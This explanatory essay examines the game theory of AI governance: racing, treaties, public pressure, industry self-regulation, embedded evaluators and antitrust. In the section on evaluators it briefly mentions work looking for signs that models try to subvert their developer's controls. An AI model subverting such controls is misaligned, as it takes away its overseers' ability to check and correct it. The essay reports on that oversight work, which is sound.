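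Judging by the race models, chip controls could make states either more or less careful. By widening the gap between the leader and its rivals, controls may give the leader time to be careful. But they can also increase hostility, which makes states in these models take more risks, and the gap may not last. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

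### What a treaty would need

Much of what theorists know about such agreements comes from environmental treaties. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that a successful treaty must change what countries gain by joining and complying. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this in two ways. It took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted members' trade in them with non-members.

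A minimum participation rule removes the danger of ratifying a treaty first. Suppose two states have the same payoffs as the hiring vendors in the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If a treaty binds nobody until both have ratified it, a state that ratifies gets 3 if the other does too and 1 if it doesn't. A state that refuses gets 1 either way, so neither state can do worse by ratifying.

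But once the treaty is in force, a state could still gain by cheating. If the other state catches it with probability *d* and the treaty then collapses, leaving each with a payoff of 1, cheating brings 5 − 4*d* on average. This is less than the 3 it gets by complying only if *d* is above 1/2. If a state caught cheating also loses trade worth 2, a detection rate above 1/3 is enough. Verification and trade benefits can therefore partly replace each other. Katzke and Futerman doubt, however, that any realistic commitment could change a state's choice when it believes its survival is at stake.

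States need to be able to detect when the others have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies that would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals did. When the companies can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will stop first.

Katzke and Futerman also draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and civilians use in much the same way. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much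 less computing power.

Their optimism is harder to share in 2026, because the companies that might build superintelligence also sell their models to the public and use the same kinds of data centres for both. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is being used to serve customers or to train the next model. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips or the companies' records, which contain secrets the companies want to protect.

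The leader could also reward the laggard for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal is self-enforcing because each side loses its benefit if it cheats. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. Chesterman's proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency rests on a similar bargain, modelled on the one that gives countries help with nuclear energy if they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

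The United States could offer access to advanced chips as a reward for joining an AI treaty, but it now withholds those chips to stay ahead, so offering them would mean giving up some of its lead. China is also less likely to value them if it can make its own. China has benefits to offer too. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, which the American think tank NIPP (2026) regards as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, and by July 2026 it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If each power builds its own club, a country that dislikes the limits in one can join the other, so both will have a reason to keep their limits loose.

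## What can the public contribute, and what stands in its way?

Governments would have more reason to agree on strict limits if their citizens demanded them. Many people say they want limits, including 64% of Americans in the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, but people can answer a poll without giving anything up.

Members of the public can influence AI as customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product, as voters who support candidates who would regulate it, or as litigants who ask a court to stop it. They can also be bystanders, who are harmed by a product that someone else chose. In the hiring case, the employers are the customers and the applicants are bystanders. An applicant who refuses to let the tool assess her loses her chance of the job, while the vendor loses nothing. The people with the most reason to object to the tool therefore can't put pressure on the vendor by refusing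 to buy it, though they can still vote or sue.

### A little each, or a lot for a few

Suppose a safety law would cost five AI developers $200 million each and be worth $20 to each of 100 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars fighting the law, while a citizen who spent an evening studying it would give up time worth more than the $20 she stood to gain. Small groups are also easier to organise, as Olson argued.

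If one voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the law passes, her vote gains her 0.002 cents on average and gains the public as a whole $2,000. A purely selfish person should therefore stay at home, but if she cares even 1% as much about each fellow citizen as about herself, voting is worth about $20 to her. However, she has only one vote to cover AI, taxes, health care and everything else, and she has to find out what each candidate would do.

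People who join a boycott have to give up the product. If a company with 50 million subscribers would change its policy only after losing a tenth of them, five million people would have to leave, and each would rather keep the service while others leave. Suing alone is even harder. An applicant who lost $500 because of a biased tool won't spend $50,000 to prove it.

### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

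Self-driving cars are a stark example of the customer's dilemma, because somebody has to decide in advance what a car should do in a crash that not everyone can survive. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

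Participants were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. When they imagined riding in one with a family member, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. They still rated the sacrifice as the more moral choice.

Suppose a city of a million people, who all walk and ride equally often, has ten such crashes a year. Each kills either one passenger or ten pedestrians. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in deaths per 100,000 people.

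| | Other cars save the most people | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car saves the most people** | 1 | 11 |
| **Own car protects its passengers** | 0 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others buy, a resident is safer in a car that protects its passengers, but everyone is safer if all cars save the most people than if all cars protect their passengers. A person who never walks anywhere is not in this dilemma, because the added risk from his choice falls entirely on pedestrians.

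A law could require every self-driving car to save the most people, but the participants didn't want one. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was also lower with such a law (21) than without it (59).

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore cost lives. As a crude illustration, suppose self-driving cars would make up 59% of traffic without the law and 21% with it, that 1,000 people a year now die on the roads, and that these cars prevent 90% of the deaths in the traffic they replace. Then 469 people would die each year without the law and at least 790 with it, even if the required programming prevented every remaining death in self-driving traffic. But the participants were rating an unfamiliar product in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues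 acknowledge that the gap may not last.

Later studies suggest that the dilemma depends heavily on how researchers describe it. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik had people divide £50,000 between a car that saves the most people and one that protects its passenger. Participants who imagined themselves only as the passenger gave £10,040 less to the life-saving car than to the protective one. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians gave the life-saving car £30,027 more than the other. A second experiment produced similar results.

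But the new wording also changes the choice. A real buyer's risk as a pedestrian depends on other people's cars, not her own. Someone who might be either inside or in front of the same car is in effect choosing a rule for all cars. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would buy the life-saving car, but it suggests they might vote for it if they remembered that they are pedestrians too.

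In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. Participants' buying preferences mostly matched their moral views. The largest group in Britain wanted cars to save the most people, while most Japanese participants wanted them to save pedestrians. But when the British participants imagined often having a young relative in the car, the share choosing a car that protects its occupants rose from 23% to 57%. An earlier Japanese survey found much the same dilemma as in the United States, according to *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023).

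Compulsory settings put buyers off in both countries. About 77% of the British participants would buy a car with at least one of the three settings, but only 47% would buy one if every car had to protect its occupants. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that letting buyers choose may save the most lives, at least at first, because more people would switch to safer cars. However, pedestrians would then have no say over the settings of cars that might hit them.

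Outside these extreme cases, people may be more generous. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 Germans to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle was safest for the car's own passenger, but on average participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined being that passenger. This study may be a better guide to most AI products than the extreme cases are, since a customer who chooses a safer chatbot gives up some money or convenience rather than her life. But moving a car on a screen is free, so the result doesn't show how much people would pay.

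### Users who can tell good regulators from bad

Customers who want a safe product may have to rely on a regulator to check it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled whether the regulator would do so. In each modelled encounter, a user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to build it safely, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. As in LaCroix and Mohseni's model of guidelines, people copy those who are doing better.

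In the main example, each adoption adds 4 to the payoffs of both the developer and the regulator, whose funding depends on people using AI. Building safely lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a penalty lowers it by 1.5. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5.

If users ignore the regulator, it receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it doesn't enforce them and keeps the 0.5 it would have spent. Developers then have no reason to build safely, however large the penalty, because nobody imposes it. Users adopt the unsafe system only if it still does them more good than harm.

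The government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing an offender by 1.5 and everyone uses AI, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, there are too few offenders to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns.

The outcome is better if users can tell good regulators from bad ones and adopt only systems that a good one oversees. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses these users, and the funding they bring. Even when there are no offenders left to catch, it does better to enforce if

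(share of discerning users) × (regulator's benefit from each adoption) > (cost of enforcement)

If the benefit is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, one discerning user in eight is enough to keep the regulator honest, even if the other seven would adopt anything. If enforcement costs 5, which is plausible for systems that are very hard to test, discerning users can't make it worthwhile by themselves. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI and help users learn which regulators are reliable.

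Their model assumes that everyone can see a regulator's reputation without effort. In reality, somebody has to check it, and that work is another public good because the careful user's checking also protects the seven careless ones.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of checking in its model. Each user deals repeatedly with one developer, and trusting the developer means checking on it less often. Suppose they meet for ten rounds, a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs it 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but averages 0.39 a round over the ten rounds from a user who checks and leaves after the first. Safe development is more profitable if more than about 11% of users check.

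But once nearly all developers are safe, users who check bear a cost while the others benefit without checking, so checking declines and unsafe products can return. In a simulation with these payoffs, developers stayed safe when the cost of checking was low. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and when it cost 1, developers became unsafe and most users stopped using AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs penalties larger than the cost of safety, and checks with a low enough cost for users to make them at least occasionally. The simulation suggests that a very low cost of checking can partly make up for weak penalties.

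Journalists can check AI developers once on behalf of many readers, so that each reader doesn't have to. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model users who follow media reports on which developers are safe. If a sale is worth 4, safety costs 1 and all users follow the same reports, developers earn more by being safe only if the reports are right more than 62.5% of the time. They cite Google, which improved its AI search answers after the media widely reported one that recommended putting glue on pizza. Anyone could see that answer was wrong, but bias in a hiring tool takes much more work to uncover. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add that commentators have their own interests and may save money by not investigating.

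All of these models leave out bystanders. They assign a payoff of 0 to anyone who doesn't adopt the system, as if refusing it were complete protection. The applicants never adopted the hiring tool, but it can still harm them. Careful employers will protect them only if the regulator those employers trust tests for bias as well as accuracy.

### Elections and a lawsuit

Bystanders who can't boycott AI companies can still vote. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI companies together spent $250 million before the US midterm elections of November 2026 to influence who would write the rules for their industries. Matching that sum with one-dollar donations would have required nearly every American adult to give.

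Much of the AI money went into the primaries, where each party picks its candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest AI campaign networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

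The industry did worse in November. White reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Of that money, $74.7 million went to the losing side of those races and $28.3 million to the winning side. Most of the Republicans AI groups supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

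These defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing the AI industry. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. White's totals also include crypto money. By late October, according to Bot Mutiny, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

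Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both accounts fit Olson's theory in one respect. A data centre places much of its burden on the people living nearby, who have a strong reason to organise, while the risk of an AI catastrophe gives nobody in particular a reason to act first.

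The industry's money may also have effects that don't show up in election results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that crypto and AI groups backed candidates who were always going to win. Supporting them doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it may make them more willing to listen to the industry. Other politicians may also have noticed how much money a state legislator attracted by writing an AI bill.

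On 12 November, a week after the elections, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

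Such groups partly solve the litigant's problem, because their donors share a cost that no single bystander would pay. Suing five developers at once also has an advantage over asking one to stop, because an order against all five would prevent any of them from taking the others' customers. Companies elsewhere could continue, however, and the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that a law on business practices covers a danger that is mostly in the future.

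### Is the public really one of the players?

Describing the public as one more player can make it look stronger than it is. In Strümke and colleagues' account of the developer's dilemma, society has an interest in ethical AI but no choice to make. Alalawi and colleagues match one user with one developer. But a real developer may have millions of users and hardly notice when one leaves, while that user may need the product for her job.

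Companies can also change what the public wants and what it can choose. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that carmakers may advertise to influence buyers and lobby to influence regulators. A payoff table that takes people's preferences as given leaves out this influence. Strümke and colleagues add that laws against everything that could be unethical would hurt small firms more than large ones, and so reinforce the imbalance of power between users and providers.

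Voters choose the government that sets the rules for everyone else, a power the other players lack. A customer who wants cars to protect pedestrians has to accept more risk herself while others free ride, but a voter can support a rule that binds all buyers equally. The industry's losses in November also showed that money has limits in elections. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is much more likely since the elections, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

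This power works slowly and only when enough voters want the rule. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys approved of life-saving cars but opposed a law requiring them. Many bystanders also have no vote where it would count most. An applicant in Nigeria rejected by an American company's tool can't vote in American elections, and her own government has much less influence over the company than the American government does.

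## Can AI companies police one another?

A law can bind every company at once, but first enough voters have to want it and politicians have to pass it. Companies might act sooner if they made an agreement among themselves and checked that everyone kept it.

Even companies that never cheat need such checks. Suppose the two vendors of hiring tools have promised each other to make repairs every month, and each will stop for good once it suspects the other of cheating. Both keep the promise, but each has a 5% chance every month of wrongly suspecting the other, for example by mistaking a quick test for a skipped one. The chance that they are still cooperating after a year is 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 29%. If inspections cut the monthly chance of a mistake to 0.5%, the chance that cooperation lasts the year rises to 89%. Askell and colleagues counted trust among the things that help rivals cooperate,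 and good evidence lets the vendors cooperate with less trust.

### What Ostrom found

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people who shared a resource managed it themselves, without dividing it into private holdings or handing it to the state, the two solutions economists had long recommended. A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of every fine. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for their fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They needed no inspector, because a fisher whose turn had come would notice a rival's boat in his spot.

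Other groups that Ostrom studied failed. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

1. It is clear who belongs to the group and what resource they share.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and the members, and they answer to the members or are members themselves.
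5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government respects the members' right to organise themselves.
8. In large systems, small groups work within larger ones, and each level has its own tasks.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) compared these principles with 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found them well supported. But most of the evidence comes from farmers, fishers and foresters, who suffer themselves when they ruin their resource. The principles are less informative about a group whose carelessness mainly hurts outsiders, such as the hiring vendors.

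A club of frontier developers would have few members, which would make cooperation easier. But unlike the fishers of Alanya, who could chase a stranger's boat away from their water, the members couldn't stop a newcomer with enough chips from training a model. If they slowed down, a company outside the club could overtake them.

AI companies also have no agreed penalties. If a company breaks a promise, its rivals can respond mainly by relaxing their own precautions, as OpenAI's safety framework allows. Milder penalties do less damage when the accusation is wrong. Suppose the two vendors, with their 5% chance of error, suspend repairs for two months after a suspicion instead of stopping for good. With the profits from the prisoner's dilemma, each then earns a long-run average of 2.67 a month, compared with 3 if they never made a mistake and 1 if cooperation ended. A two-month suspension still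 deters cheating if it follows at least 70% of the months in which a vendor cheats.

It also matters who chooses the penalties. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments in which groups shared a resource. Groups whose members could fine each other but not talk gained little, because the fines used up most of the benefit. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum.

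AI governance has some of the nested levels. Companies have safety teams, an industry body exchanges methods, California and the EU have laws, and the United States and China have announced a channel for incidents. But these levels are barely connected. For instance, an industry body that caught a member cheating would have no established way to refer the case to a regulator with the power to act.

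### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects each plant, and INPO grades it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's, and the industry's insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

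Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that nuclear companies let competitors' engineers into their plants because, after Three Mile Island, every company believed that one more accident, at any plant, could finish the whole industry. But peer pressure alone was not always enough. The industry's own safety body, INPO, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and the two top executives soon left.

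Reactors have run much better since INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s, and output rose from 56% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator also became stricter after 1979 and ownership of the plants later changed. INPO's task was also easier than an AI club's would be, because most of its members were regional monopolies that could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another.

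In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the late 1980s, the American Chemical Manufacturers Association began requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care, in which they promised to follow codes on pollution, transport and plant safety. At first, members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check the reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

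*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) used emissions from 1987 to 1996 to assess Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members. A company could free ride by joining and sharing in the programme's good name without doing the work. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) similarly found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution, weighted by harmfulness, than comparable plants of non-members.

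The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while pollution harms the neighbours. If AI follows this pattern, a club without penalties could do a good deal to stop members' models from attacking members' own systems, but very little to protect job applicants.

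### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's nearest equivalent to these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum pays for safety research and publishes methods for testing models. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about security weaknesses, threats and worrying new abilities in their models.

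This is useful to companies that want to be careful but don't know how. But the forum was not set up to inspect or punish its members, so it resembles the early Responsible Care more than INPO. In its first two years it also included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, but on the companies' terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Since then, evaluators have started working inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called embedding evaluators this way the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according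 to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

That update, of 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models misbehave, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. The terms below come from the companies, the evaluators, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

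| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its findings, without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
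| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | A report on released models only, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

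Outside evaluators have less access at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but points out that Altman had pledged employee-level access in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls.

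Some terms protect the evaluators from pressure. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will list the requests OpenAI turned down, and the safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the unredacted report. Other terms could keep a lot from the public. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable ones. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently.

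METR has already published results from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews with staff, and was unpaid apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

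However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, but it points to a problem for any agreement to slow down, because the facts that would prove a company's restraint may also help its rivals go faster. An evaluator can get around this by seeing everything and publishing only a verdict, though rivals must then trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's word.

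That judgement is not yet very precise. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. If the companies had agreed on a limit of 1.5 times the earlier rate, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic was keeping to it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This objection applies to claims that a model is safe, but much less to a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because an evaluator with access to the company's records could check when training finished and when researchers started using the model.

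### Who employs the inspector?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Its public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could publish a protest but could not stay.

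It is also unsettled who should pay for independent evaluation. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work. But Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. An evaluator that depends on a company for business has a reason to be lenient with it. If all the developers paid into one fund, as INPO's members pay dues, no single company could punish a harsh evaluator by cutting its budget.

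In Ostrom's terms, today's evaluators monitor a member but aren't accountable to the group. No rival can send METR into Anthropic to investigate a suspicion, and Anthropic doesn't need OpenAI's consent to end METR's access. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) describe an alternative in which several developers would hire the same auditor and agree to pause certain work if any of their models failed the auditor's tests for dangerous abilities.

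METR could become such an auditor, since it now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also assessed several rivals at once, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and approved which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The participants made no promise to one another, so a bad result for one company created no duty for the others. Even a promise to act on the result would be an advance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

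### Would it be legal?

A promise between the participants could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors plainly agree to produce less, courts treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it did any good. If the two hiring vendors agreed to release no new tools until spring, employers would have fewer tools and might pay more for them. A judge could treat an agreement between AI developers to delay their next models the same way, whatever its purpose.

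Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who disagreed should ask Congress to change the law.

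Authorities also have reason to distrust rivals who agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers were accused of holding back safety measures, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to allow time for safety work. But a regulator who sees only the agreement may struggle to tell the difference.

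Many kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can usually share information about security weaknesses and test results, as long as they leave out prices and release plans. A 1984 statute, which Congress extended in 1993, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and limits damages if the partners have notified the government. Companies can also write a common testing standard, provided each decides for itself when to release a model. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined a range of cooperative schemes under European law and concluded that careful design could reduce the legal risk of most of them.

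An agreement among AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would fall between a testing standard and a limit on output. Supporters could argue that the wait gives each company time to test, and a court might then weigh its benefits against its harms. No company can be sure in advance that a court would do so, and a company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage. Hiring a common auditor would not remove the risk, because courts can find that rivals who coordinate through a third party have made an agreement.

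Even a public offer to wait longer if rivals do the same can cause antitrust trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for telling investors on a conference call how it would set prices if its competitor went along. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An offer about safety differs from one about prices, but a cautious company lawyer would probably still advise against making one. Each company can still adopt a waiting period independently and hope the others follow.

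In 2023, Anthropic urged regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws permit. Instead, in December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the answer. Amodei's call for government support in September 2026 implied that AI companies still had no antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown.

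Informal approval from the White House would not protect AI companies from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies had no immunity for price-fixing just because officials had known about it and perhaps tacitly approved it. OpenAI has offered to work without government support on common rules for slowing or stopping AI development, but this would carry more legal risk than working with that support.

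Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before, including a temporary one in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. In 2020 the government used it to let competitors coordinate the supply of protective equipment during the pandemic. A similar exemption for AI could cover a fixed list of safety measures, require an official to attend the meetings, and expire on a set date. It would let companies agree on a waiting period but not on prices.

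## Which laws would make responsible development pay?

If a law imposed the same waiting period on every developer, companies would not need an agreement with each other or an exemption from antitrust law. Laws can also ban or fine careless development, make developers pay for the harm they do, or reward those who take care, and each method requires different information.

| Method | Example for the hiring tool | What the authority must be able to observe |
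|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may sell a tool that has not passed a bias test | Whether the tool is biased, before it goes on sale |
| Fine | A vendor pays if inspectors find that its tool is biased | Which vendors broke the rule, often enough to deter them |
| Liability | A vendor compensates the applicants it has wronged | Who suffered harm, what caused it and, usually, whether the vendor was careless |
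| Reward | A vendor with a fair tool gets a subsidy | Whether every vendor that claims the subsidy has earned it |

In the prisoner's dilemma between the two vendors, a vendor gains $2 million by selling a biased tool while its rival repairs its own. A fine slightly above $2 million removes that gain if inspectors always catch the biased tool. If they catch it only a quarter of the time, the fine has to exceed $8 million, but the vendor earns only $5 million and may be unable to pay. Once a fine exceeds what the vendor can pay, better inspection deters more than a bigger fine.

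Liability law doesn't require lawmakers to predict which harms AI will cause, because courts can act after somebody is hurt. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 3% to 1%. If all the victims can prove what hurt them, the precaution saves the vendor $2 million in expected compensation, so the vendor will take it. If only a third can, it saves about $0.7 million, and the vendor won't. Rejected applicants, for example, may struggle to prove their case because they seldom learn why they were rejected.

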